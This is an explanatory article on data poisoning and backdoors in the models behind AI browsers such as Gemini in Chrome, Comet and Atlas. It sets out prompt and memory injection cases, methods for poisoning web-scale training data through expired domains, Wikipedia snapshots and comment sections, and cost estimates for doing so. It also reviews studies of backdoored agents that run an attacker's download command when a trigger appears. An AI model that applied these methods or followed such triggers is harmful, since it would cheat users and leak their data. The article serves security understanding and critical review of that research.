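# Data poisoning and hidden backdoors in the models behind AI browsers

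## How an AI browser's model is built, and where an attacker could reach it

An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The model reads the page on the user's screen and can summarise it, answer questions about it or compare it with pages open in other tabs. In agentic versions, the model also clicks links, types into boxes and fills in forms, moving from site to site until it finishes the task the user gave it.

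Very large numbers of people send their pages to the same AI browser model, because the maker does not train a separate one for each customer. A fraudster who managed to alter that model could reach all of its users at once, including those who only ever visit honest sites, whereas a fake shop can cheat only its visitors. One way to alter the model is data poisoning, which means changing or adding training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants.

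### The browsers in use in December 2026

Google has built an assistant, Gemini in Chrome, into the world's most widely used browser. When a user opens it, Chrome shares the content of the current tab with Gemini by default, and the user can add up to ten other open tabs, according to Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome*. Google's *The new era of browsing* introduced the agentic function, auto browse, in early 2026 as part of an assistant that ran on the Gemini 3 model. The user types a task, checks Gemini's proposed plan and presses a start button. Gemini then chooses which sites to visit and can access every site where the user is signed in, though it may hand control back for steps such as the final payment. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* suggests using it for shopping, travel booking and restaurant reservations, among other tasks. McNeal (2026) reported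 on 4 December, in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, that Google was opening auto browse to subscribers on a cheaper plan, in the US and India only.

Perplexity, an AI search company, released its browser Comet in July 2025 and made it free to download that October. Comet's assistant can summarise articles, send emails and buy products. In September, Cubbins (2026) reported in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason to abandon the browser* that Perplexity had moved the browser-control function behind paid credits, annoying existing subscribers. Comet was still in use in late November, when two users sued the company, alleging that it kept collecting the addresses of sites they visited after they had turned collection off, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*.

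OpenAI's shorter-lived ChatGPT Atlas launched on 21 October 2025, for macOS only, and closed on 9 August 2026. Before the closure, OpenAI published a notice, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, directing users to the ChatGPT desktop application for agentic browsing and to an extension for help inside Chrome. The continuation of Atlas's functions in other products matters because the best-known security claim about Atlas concerns the ChatGPT account behind it.

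Several older browsers have gained assistants too. Microsoft Edge has Copilot, and Firefox lets users choose among chatbots from several companies, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, has no control over how those companies train their models.

### From web text to a working agent

A language model consists of weights, the numbers that determine what it produces for any input. A large model has many billions of weights, and training sets their values automatically.

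Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer collects an enormous amount of text, mostly from the public web, and software cuts it into short pieces called tokens. For each position in the text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software then nudges the weights so that the token which really came next becomes a little more likely. In symbols, pretraining lowers the quantity

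$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_i$ for a token and $x_{<i}$ for the tokens before it. The sum runs over every document in the collection. A page that an attacker planted contributes its terms in the same way as an encyclopaedia article does, and unless a filter removes the page beforehand, nothing in the procedure treats it with suspicion.

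A pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers turn it into one through post-training, which has several stages, all smaller than pretraining. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on examples of good behaviour, such as questions with well-written answers. In preference training, people or other models compare alternative answers, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to favour the kind the raters prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed.

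An agent is a model that works in a loop. It receives an observation, such as the content of a web page together with the user's request, and produces an action, such as a click. The browser carries out the action, and the page that results becomes the next observation. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, set out how developers typically build one. They start from a base model, often one from a public repository such as Hugging Face. They then gather browsing records, each of them a sequence

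$$\tau = \{(o_1, a_1), \ldots, (o_T, a_T)\}$$

that pairs what an agent saw at each of $T$ steps, the observation $o$, with what it did, the action $a$. Finally they fine-tune the base model on these records or apply reinforcement learning. Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers increasingly send a powerful "teacher" model out to work on websites and train a cheaper "student" model on the records that result. Much of this collection runs without a person checking it. The companies behind the big commercial browsers publish little about their own agent training, and how closely it follows this outline is uncertain.

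Auto browse is cloud-based, as McNeal notes. Its clicks can happen in Chrome on the user's computer while the weights stay on Google's servers. A user can see the name of a cloud-based model and choose another from a menu, but cannot inspect the weights. Once the provider switches to new weights, everyone's requests go to the new version.

Chrome also includes Gemini Nano, a model whose weights the browser downloads to the user's computer and runs there. Google has offered it since 2024 for jobs such as detecting scams without sending data to the cloud, according to the company's statement in Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*. Chrome picks a larger or smaller variant depending on the hardware; Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) gives four billion and two billion parameters (roughly another word for weights) as examples.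 Some functions, such as proofreading, also need an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the base model. Chrome updates all these files automatically. Outsiders can study weights on a user's computer in a way they can't study weights on a server, but an attacker might also tamper with the files during the download.

### What a backdoor is

Data poisoning may bias a model generally, so that it praises a brand or repeats a false claim in every relevant answer. It may also create a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger can be a phrase, an image or a situation. An attacker who obtains the model's weights can also install a backdoor directly, without touching the developer's data, by retraining the model and passing on the altered version.

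The idea became prominent in 2017, when Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg showed in *BadNets* that an image classifier could classify road signs correctly but mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign had a particular sticker on it.

For agents, Boisvert and colleagues put the definition in symbols. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for each observation $o$, the probability of each action the agent could take. Write $\theta'$ for the weights after the attack and $t$ for the trigger. Then

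$$\pi_{\theta'}(o) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{if } t \in o \\ \pi^{*}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi^{\dagger}$ is the malicious behaviour, $\pi^{*}$ is the normal behaviour that carries out the user's task, and $t \in o$ means that the trigger appears somewhere in the observation.

One set of weights produces both behaviours. No line of code contains the "if" that the formula suggests, so an engineer who reads all the software around the model will not find the backdoor. The formula is also idealised, since a real backdoored agent misbehaves with high probability, but not every time, when the trigger is present.

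Researchers therefore measure the attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Boisvert and colleagues defined success strictly, counting an attack only if the agent sent sensitive data to the attacker's chosen address. They also recorded the task success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes, and they call an attack stealthy when both rates are high. The task success rate matters because an agent that kept failing would attract attention, and its developer would probably retrain or discard it.

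The attacker in the study only needs to know the form in which the agent receives pages and which actions it can take, not the model's weights or the details of the training run. The trigger can look harmless and doesn't have to read like an instruction.

### Prompt injection, stored memory and poisoned weights

Discussions of AI browser security often conflate attacks that differ in what they change and how many people they reach. The differences are clearer in a hypothetical example where a user asks an AI browser to find a replacement water filter for under $40 and put it in the basket.

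Suppose a seller hides text on a product page, where human visitors can't see it, that directs AI agents to a $90 filter. The agent reads the text and follows it. This is prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in content that a model reads while in use. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the attack no longer affects a user who starts a new session and shops elsewhere, though the page may still mislead other people's agents. Google warns that such instructions can also appear in emails and documents, and that they might lead an agent to post private information in public. Prompt injection accounts for much of the official caution about AI browsers, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the research firm Gartner both consider too risky for most organisations.

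Even if every page is trustworthy, the assistant's stored memory could contain a false note that the user always buys from a certain seller. ChatGPT and some other assistants keep notes about a user's preferences and use them in later conversations. A planted note works much like a repeated injection. It affects one account, on every device where the user signs in, until someone deletes it.

In October 2025, within days of the Atlas launch, the browser security company LayerX claimed to have found a way to plant hidden instructions in ChatGPT's memory. By its account, the attack uses cross-site request forgery and begins when a user who is logged in to ChatGPT clicks a malicious link. The linked page sends a request to ChatGPT's site, and the user's browser automatically attaches the login credentials, so the site accepts the request as the user's own. The request writes the instructions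 into the account's memory, and they take effect the next time the user asks ChatGPT for something ordinary. In LayerX's demonstration, the user asked for programming help and received a script that would fetch code from an attacker's server, with a warning that LayerX thought was easy to miss. The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025) reported that the instructions persist until the user deletes them in the settings.

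OpenAI disputed the finding. A spokesperson told the trade publication CSO Online that the company could not reproduce the attack, did not believe Atlas was vulnerable to it and had seen no evidence of real attempts to use it. LayerX had withheld the technical details to avoid helping attackers, which is normal practice but left outsiders with little to check. The Hacker News relayed the company's account without adding its own test. The claim is best treated as unconfirmed, and LayerX has a commercial interest in browser security.

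According to LayerX, the flaw was in ChatGPT's memory and affected ChatGPT users in any browser, so closing Atlas would not by itself fix it. LayerX considered Atlas users more exposed because Atlas kept them logged in by default and let through 97 of the 103 malicious pages and attacks that LayerX tried. LayerX also wrote, imprecisely, that the attack tainted the language model's "core" memory. Even if the attack worked as described, it would not change the model's weights or any other customer's account.

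An attacker can poison the model's weights by getting material into its training data months before the errand. The trained model then tends to choose a certain seller whenever, say, a particular brand name appears on the page. It can put the wrong filter in the basket even when the shops are honest and the browser has no saved memories, and the same can happen to every other user of that model who looks at a page with that brand name on it. Clearing the history, deleting the memories and reinstalling the browser do not change a model on the provider's servers, which only someone who controls the weights can repair.

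A backdoor can be hard to tell from an injection because an attacker may place the trigger on a page. In both cases, the agent visits a page and misbehaves. But a filter that searches the page for suspicious instructions may find none, because the trigger is an innocuous phrase. One rough check would be to show the same page to an unrelated model. An injected instruction may well work on both models, whereas a backdoor should affect only models that have learned it.

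An attacker can also turn an injection into a backdoor. If the agent that reads the hostile page is a teacher collecting browsing records, its bad action goes into those records, and training on them carries it into the student's weights. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. The injection lasts for one session, but the student may repeat the action for any user whenever the trigger appears again.

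### The entry points

An attacker who wants to change the model itself, and not just one session or one account, has five main places to try:

- the web text that developers gather for pretraining, which includes pages that strangers can write or edit;
- the browsing records that teach an agent to act, which an attacker could supply directly or corrupt by planting content on the sites where a teacher model works;
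- user data and ratings, such as the "good response" and "bad response" buttons in Gemini in Chrome, wherever a provider trains on them or on what its users browse;
- a base model from an outside supplier, which may already contain a backdoor when the developer downloads it;
- the update files that carry new weights and adapters to users' computers.

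## How poisoned web pages enter pretraining, and how few are needed

Anyone who can put text on the web can try to poison a developer's corpus, the text gathered for pretraining, without access to the developer's computers. But the developer chooses which pages to collect and throws most of them away, so a planted page may never reach the model. Until 2023, researchers studying poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker's examples were already in the training data.

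### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider can poison training data. One targets datasets of captioned images, which are used to train models to handle pictures as well as text. Publishers of these datasets often distribute only a list of web addresses and captions, because the images take up too much storage or raise copyright and privacy problems. Each developer then downloads the images from the listed addresses, sometimes years later. By then, some owners have stopped paying for their domain names, so anyone can register a lapsed name and serve a different picture from the old address. The team called this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the developer see different content at the same address.

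At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for $60 a year. That is roughly 40,000 of the 400 million or so images listed in LAION-400M, and far fewer can do damage. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of that dataset and trained a model on it. In 60% of cases, the model gave a targeted picture the wrong label they had chosen. They also bought some of the lapsed domains and logged requests to them. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already carried out this attack and found none.

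An attacker can't easily keep control of a Wikipedia page, because volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. But Wikipedia doesn't allow developers to crawl the live site, and instead publishes a snapshot of the whole encyclopaedia twice a month. If a false edit is live when the snapshot software copies the article, it stays in that snapshot permanently. The software copied articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, in most cases to within about half an hour. Using these predictions and 18 months of records on how fast editors reverted changes, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from about 1% to 25%. The team made no edits, and expected bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

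Some of these attacks have since become harder. Six of the image datasets now include a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The researchers also gave the most popular download program an optional check that discards any picture whose hash doesn't match. When switched on, the check prevents split-view poisoning.

However, the check can discard most of a dataset. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because site owners had resized or re-encoded the others. This loss gives developers a good reason to leave the check off. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes at all.

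For Wikipedia, the team proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day so that it could include trusted editors' corrections. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, acknowledged the problem, but the 2024 version of the paper does not mention a fix.

Neither remedy helps much with Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in open pretraining corpora. An ordinary web page can legitimately change in any way at any time. There is no trusted original to compare it against, and usually no community of editors watching it.

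### Whether a planted comment reaches the corpus

An attacker who wants to reach many ordinary websites can use their comment sections, where strangers add text to pages they don't own. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of this text would get as far as training. They split the journey into stages and multiplied the chances:

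$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page accepts comments}) \times P(\text{comment extracted}) \times P(\text{page kept})$$

Each factor after the first is the chance of passing that stage for material that has passed the stages before it.

For the first factor, the team scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive and found a comment system on 3.4% of them. It then replaced real comments in saved copies of such pages with invented questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. Before training, developers run web pages through a program that extracts the main text and drops menus and other clutter. The team ran one such program, and 71.9% of the planted comments remained.

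The remaining factor covers filtering. Graf and colleagues used the filters from Dolma 3, an open corpus whose makers have published their tools. Rules about length, repetition and odd symbols let through 28.8% of the pages. A check for English text kept 40.4% of those, and a program that scores writing quality kept 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% of the pages passed all three. The whole estimate is

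$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. This is small, but Common Crawl is so large that 0.13% of it is more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of the total.

The filters removed most of the poison, but seemingly by accident. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% passed, and the researchers did not consider the difference from the 5.5% for poisoned pages significant. The filters assess each page as a whole, so a planted comment mostly passes or fails with the article above it. Survival also did not improve significantly when a language model rewrote the comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback. Developers therefore can't infer from a low pass rate that the filters recognise poison.

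Using the same analysis, Graf and colleagues found that online advertising fails at extraction, although it looks like an even easier route because advertisers can pay to place their own words on thousands of sites. Common Crawl saves each page as the server first sends it, before any scripts run. The advertisements are missing at that point because an automated auction fills the space only when a browser runs the scripts. Among more than a million advertising slots in the archive, 92.9% were empty placeholders, and the team found no text advertisements.

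Some crawlers run the scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 pages again in a full browser. Most slots now filled, but 76% of them held the advertisement in a separate frame from another site. Browsers block a page from reading such frames, so the advertiser's words stayed out of the extracted text. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but all of it was Google's automatic topic links or stray program code, neither of which an advertiser controls. The result covers only advertisements that networks place automatically, not sponsored articles, which a site publishes as part of its own text. An attacker would have to arrange sponsored articles site by site.

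### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Whether 0.13% is worrying depends on how much poisoned text it takes to compromise a model. Researchers used to express this amount as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. On that view, large models are safer because their developers train them on more text, so an attacker would have to plant more poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. Their study, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, was the largest pretraining poisoning experiment at the time.

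The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes at half and at double that ratio, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and they repeated every run three times with different random seeds.

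The backdoor was simple and was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The team chose this behaviour partly because it can be measured after pretraining alone, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can't be measured until the model has learned to refuse them.

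To measure gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $p$ is a language model's probability for each token, as in the pretraining formula. A perplexity of 10 means, roughly, that the model's prediction at each step was as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The team had each poisoned model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant that the text had visibly broken down.

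The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in all the models where the attack worked. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. If poisoning required 0.1% of the training text, as previously assumed, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 such documents for the largest model.

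The models also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which would make up for the extra clean text they train on. The experiment didn't separate these two effects. It also tested only three quantities of poisoned documents, so the real threshold for this backdoor could be anywhere between 100 and 250.

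### Mixing, timing and fine-tuning

Training 13-billion-parameter models from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues used a cheaper method to find out what else affects the number of poisoned documents needed. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose makers published copies saved throughout its training, and resumed training from one of these copies with poisoned documents added. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German.

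The team varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5% by changing how often batches contained poison and how much each poisoned batch contained. A batch is the group of examples a model processes before each update to its weights. Success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, although it needed more of them when poison made up a large part of a batch. The researchers suspect that learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate updates, and each batch gives only one, however much poison it contains. This is unlikely to hinder a real attacker, whose pages would be scattered thinly through the corpus.

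Timing made little difference to how easily the model learned. The researchers added solid batches of poison to copies saved about a quarter of the way through Pythia's training, halfway through and almost at the end, and in each case about four batches were enough. Each batch held 1,024 examples, so that is some 4,000 poisoned examples, far more than 250. The "constant" in the paper's title means that the number hardly changes with the amount of clean data. It can still differ a great deal between one behaviour or training set-up and another. (Clean training after the poison did weaken the backdoor slowly.)

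The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. They also repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Reaching an 80% success rate took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

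Formulas that the team fitted to the fine-tuning results put the relationship like this, where $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples, $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\text{ASR}$ is the attack success rate:

$$\beta \sim \log\frac{\log n}{\log(1/\text{ASR})}$$

The logarithm of a logarithm grows very slowly. As $n$ goes from 1,000 to 100,000, $\log n$ rises from 6.9 to 11.5, but $\log \log n$ rises only from 1.9 to 2.4. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit nearly as well, so this one is better read as a description of their data than as a law.

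Other choices in fine-tuning mattered more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and cutting it to a sixteenth on GPT-3.5-turbo raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The order of the examples also mattered. In the Llama experiments, poison scattered evenly through the data worked best, and poison placed entirely at the start mostly failed because the clean examples that followed undid it.

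### From 250 documents to 190,000 pages

Graf and colleagues combined their estimate with the figure of 250. If each attempt has a 0.13% chance of putting a poisoned page into the corpus, an attacker who wants 250 such pages must try

$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000$$

web pages. The table follows those pages through the stages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left of 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
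| Page has a comment system | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Comment remains in the extracted text | 71.9% | 4,645 |
| Page passes the rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 1,338 |
| Page passes the English check | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes the quality score | 47.1% | 255 |

Most of the attempts fail immediately because the page has nowhere to comment, so the attacker would post fewer than 6,500 comments, which spammers with automated tools can manage.

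The estimate is generous to the attacker in counting every page with a comment system, since many sites require an account to post. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) let people post without one. An attacker limited to those would have to try about 820,000 pages. The researchers give a range of 100,000 to one million.

These results all come from simulation. To avoid harming real sites, the team posted comments only on test sites it ran itself, and spam protection on live sites might stop many more comments. The sampled pages came from a crawl, so the calculation also assumes that the crawler returns after the comment appears. The big AI companies run their own crawlers and filters, which may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's.

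A more serious problem is that the calculation combines figures for two different kinds of poison. Souly and colleagues used long documents that were mostly gibberish. The planted comments were a few sentences of fluent English, perhaps 50 tokens each, or about 3% of the length of an average poisoned document. Nobody has shown that 250 pages, each with one such comment, would give a model a backdoor.

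Longer stretches of gibberish might not reach the training data, because some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose first. When Graf and colleagues tried this, only 1.2% of the gibberish poison survived, compared with 65.3% of plain claims that one company was better than another. They therefore tested whether planted comments could bias a model's opinions rather than whether they could install a backdoor. The figure of 190,000 roughly indicates the effort involved, but it doesn't come from an attack that anyone has carried out.

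These experiments also fall well short of demonstrating an attack on an AI browser. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and leading commercial models are much bigger. A model that produced gibberish whenever a certain company's name came up would be a nuisance, and a rival might pay for it, but it wouldn't spend a user's money or leak a password. Souly and colleagues did not show that any of their backdoors would survive the post-training that a commercial assistant goes through.

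### Tests of the constant number in 2026

No other group appears to have repeated the pretraining experiment under the same conditions. Several studies from the autumn of 2026 are similar enough to partly support its finding or narrow its scope.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran 161 fine-tuning experiments on a 4-billion-parameter model. Their backdoor made an agent leak the user's credentials while doing its assigned task. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success better than their share of the data did, but more were needed. The team counted a backdoor as working if its attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, and success became common only from about 1,000. Runs with 750 did not reliably succeed even when those examples made up 49% of the data.

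The clean data still helped hide the backdoor. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also misbehaved without the trigger, which would make them easier to catch. The study is weaker evidence than the original by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant, because its clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, while theirs varied a hundredfold. Near the threshold, results also depended heavily on chance, with success rates from 23% to 99.7% across four runs that differed only in their random seed.

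The choice of poisoned examples can matter as much as their number. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, changing which poisoned fine-tuning examples they used but not how many. Attack success ranged from 3% to 80%. Most experiments, including those of Souly and colleagues, generate or pick their poison at random, so a careful attacker might need less of it. But finding the strong sets took hundreds of trial fine-tuning runs, which is feasible on a small scale but would be extremely expensive if each trial meant pretraining a new model.

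Adding clean data can help poisoned examples create a backdoor instead of diluting their effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found sets of poisoned examples that failed to create a backdoor when a model was fine-tuned on them alone, but created a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Their explanation is that the model can't tell from the poisoned examples alone which feature of the input goes with the bad behaviour. The clean examples share every feature except the trigger, which lets the model identify it. This was fine-tuning, and web text is far more varied, but the result gives developers another reason not to rely on the volume of clean data for protection. The poisoned share still matters for other kinds of harm. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) uses it to model how a language model's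 general quality declines.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the strongest evidence that 250 poisoned documents are not always enough. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then post-trained the models on clean data to act as command-line agents. They tested whether the trigger would make an agent issue an attacker's command, and counted a request as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. The command never appeared at any model size with 250 poisoned documents, and it appeared for at most 1.4% of requests with 2,500.

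At 50,000 documents, the rates for one type of trigger were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest, so neither the number of documents nor their share of the training data predicted the outcome well. Each figure comes from a single training run, and some of the scatter is probably noise. The zeros don't contradict Souly and colleagues, who tested for gibberish before post-training. Hu and colleagues tested for a more complicated behaviour, and did so after post-training, so we can't tell from their runs which difference made 250 documents too few.

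## From poisoned web text to a harmful action by an agent

An agent acts on what its model writes, so a planted behaviour could do far more damage if it makes the model write a command or a click instead of gibberish. But the behaviour would have to survive the training on clean data that turns a pretrained model into an agent.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether behaviours planted during pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then gave them clean fine-tuning and preference training. They planted four behaviours, all involving only text. Three survived: writing gibberish, repeating a private prompt, and favouring a chosen product or false fact. The fourth, answering harmful requests,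 did not measurably survive.

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues extended the test to actions. Several researchers worked on both studies, so the newer one is not an independent check on the older. The agents in the newer study worked at the command line, where a user describes a job in plain language and the agent writes a command for the computer to run. The planted behaviour was to write a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can change that script at any time, so the same planted command could steal files at first and install software later.

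### Stating a rule or showing the behaviour

The attacker in this study can only add text to the pretraining corpus. They don't know the model's design, the later training stages or the format in which the finished agent will receive requests.

Hu and colleagues wrote the poison in two ways. One was to write demonstrations of the attack, which are made-up conversations where the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. The team laid these out in 32 public chat formats but left out the one its own agents would use, since a real attacker would have to guess the target's format.

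Statements are poisoned documents that look like ordinary technical writing, such as a changelog, a forum answer or a page from a manual, but mention as fact that the trigger calls for the command. A filter that looks for chat markers or suspicious dialogues would find none in them. A language model wrote both kinds of poison, covering 500 topics in each of 20 technical fields, so that the same rule appeared in many different contexts.

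The team also compared two triggers. The rare trigger is a run of unusual characters that ordinary text doesn't contain, so the attacker has to place it where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The ordinary trigger is a particular company's name in a file path. People who work at that company probably have such paths on their computers already and mention them in requests, so the attacker doesn't need access to those computers. A security filter also can't delete the company's name from everything the agent reads without interfering with its work.

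### What the trained agents did

The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and used the design of Qwen3, an open model family. Hu and colleagues trained them from scratch on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public corpus of filtered web text, with poison making up 0.1%. Post-training contained no poison and consisted of fine-tuning on more than 140,000 examples, preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

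The researchers then gave each agent about 1,000 requests containing its trigger, on topics that did not appear in the poisoned text. As in their runs with fewer documents, they counted a request as a success if at least one of the agent's 32 answers was malicious. They did not run the commands, but a language model checked a sample from the agents trained on statements and classified well over 90% as commands that would have worked as written.

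The table gives averages over three training runs, measured after all post-training. The last column shows the share of individual answers that contained the command.

| Poison and trigger | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 4B, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, ordinary trigger | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Statement, rare trigger | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Demonstration, ordinary trigger | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
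| Demonstration, rare trigger | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With statements, larger models were more vulnerable. All three sizes were trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, so the amount of poison doesn't explain the difference. But runs varied widely. The three 1.7-billion-parameter runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% with the ordinary trigger. With the rare trigger, the ranges for the different sizes overlapped.

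Hu and colleagues expect commercial models, which are much larger, to be at least as vulnerable. They are extrapolating from three small sizes, and earlier work gives this mixed support. Zhang and colleagues saw vulnerability clearly increase with model size for only one of their four behaviours, repeating the prompt. When Graf and colleagues planted opinions in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, clean fine-tuning removed more of the effect from the larger models.

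Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor, and its first stage, fine-tuning, made the attack succeed more often. In the 4-billion-parameter models trained on statements, the success rate rose from 0.4% after pretraining to 13.1% after fine-tuning with the rare trigger, and from 30.2% to 92.0% with the ordinary trigger. Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer requests in the agent's format, which a freshly pretrained model hasn't yet learned to do. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore miss most of the problem. Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed the rates little.

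The reinforcement learning was a light test of the backdoor, however. Each of the 200 tasks called for a single answer, whereas a commercial agent may be trained on long tasks with many steps. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* therefore shows that a backdoor can survive a complete but small post-training process, but not how much of the backdoor heavier training would remove.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After all the post-training, the poisoned models trained on statements got the first word of the command right in 67.2% of test tasks, compared with 64.6% for the clean model.

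The poisoned agents also never issued the malicious command on a standard set of 300 command-line requests. When the trigger was removed from the rare-trigger requests, they issued it in at most 0.06% of answers. Clean models never issued it, even with the trigger present, so the poison must be the cause.

It is less certain that the company's name alone sets off the ordinary-trigger backdoor. The requests in that test were setup jobs, and at least some asked for a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script was already a natural response. For the rare trigger, the team excluded download and installation jobs because they might set off the behaviour by themselves. Hu and colleagues do not report testing the same setup jobs with a different company's name in the path. The type of request may therefore account for some of the 92.7%, and the gap between the two triggers may be smaller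 than it appears in the table.

### One success in 32 tries

Counting any success in 32 tries makes an uncommon behaviour look common. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of issuing the malicious command each time it answers a request. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{32} \approx 0.275$$

so an agent that behaves properly 99% of the time would score about 27%. As 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, points out, 92.7% is not the chance that a single run goes wrong. The single-try figure for the same agents is 50.9%, which is still very high. For the rare trigger it is only 1.8%.

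Comparing the two measures also shows that the rare trigger worked unevenly across requests. If every request had the same 1.8% chance of producing the command on each try, the formula would give a score of about 44%, but the measured score was 10.5%. So roughly nine in ten requests never produced the command in 32 tries, while the rest produced it in about 17% of answers. Something about the wording or the task evidently made certain requests much riskier, and an attacker who identified it could choose targets accordingly.

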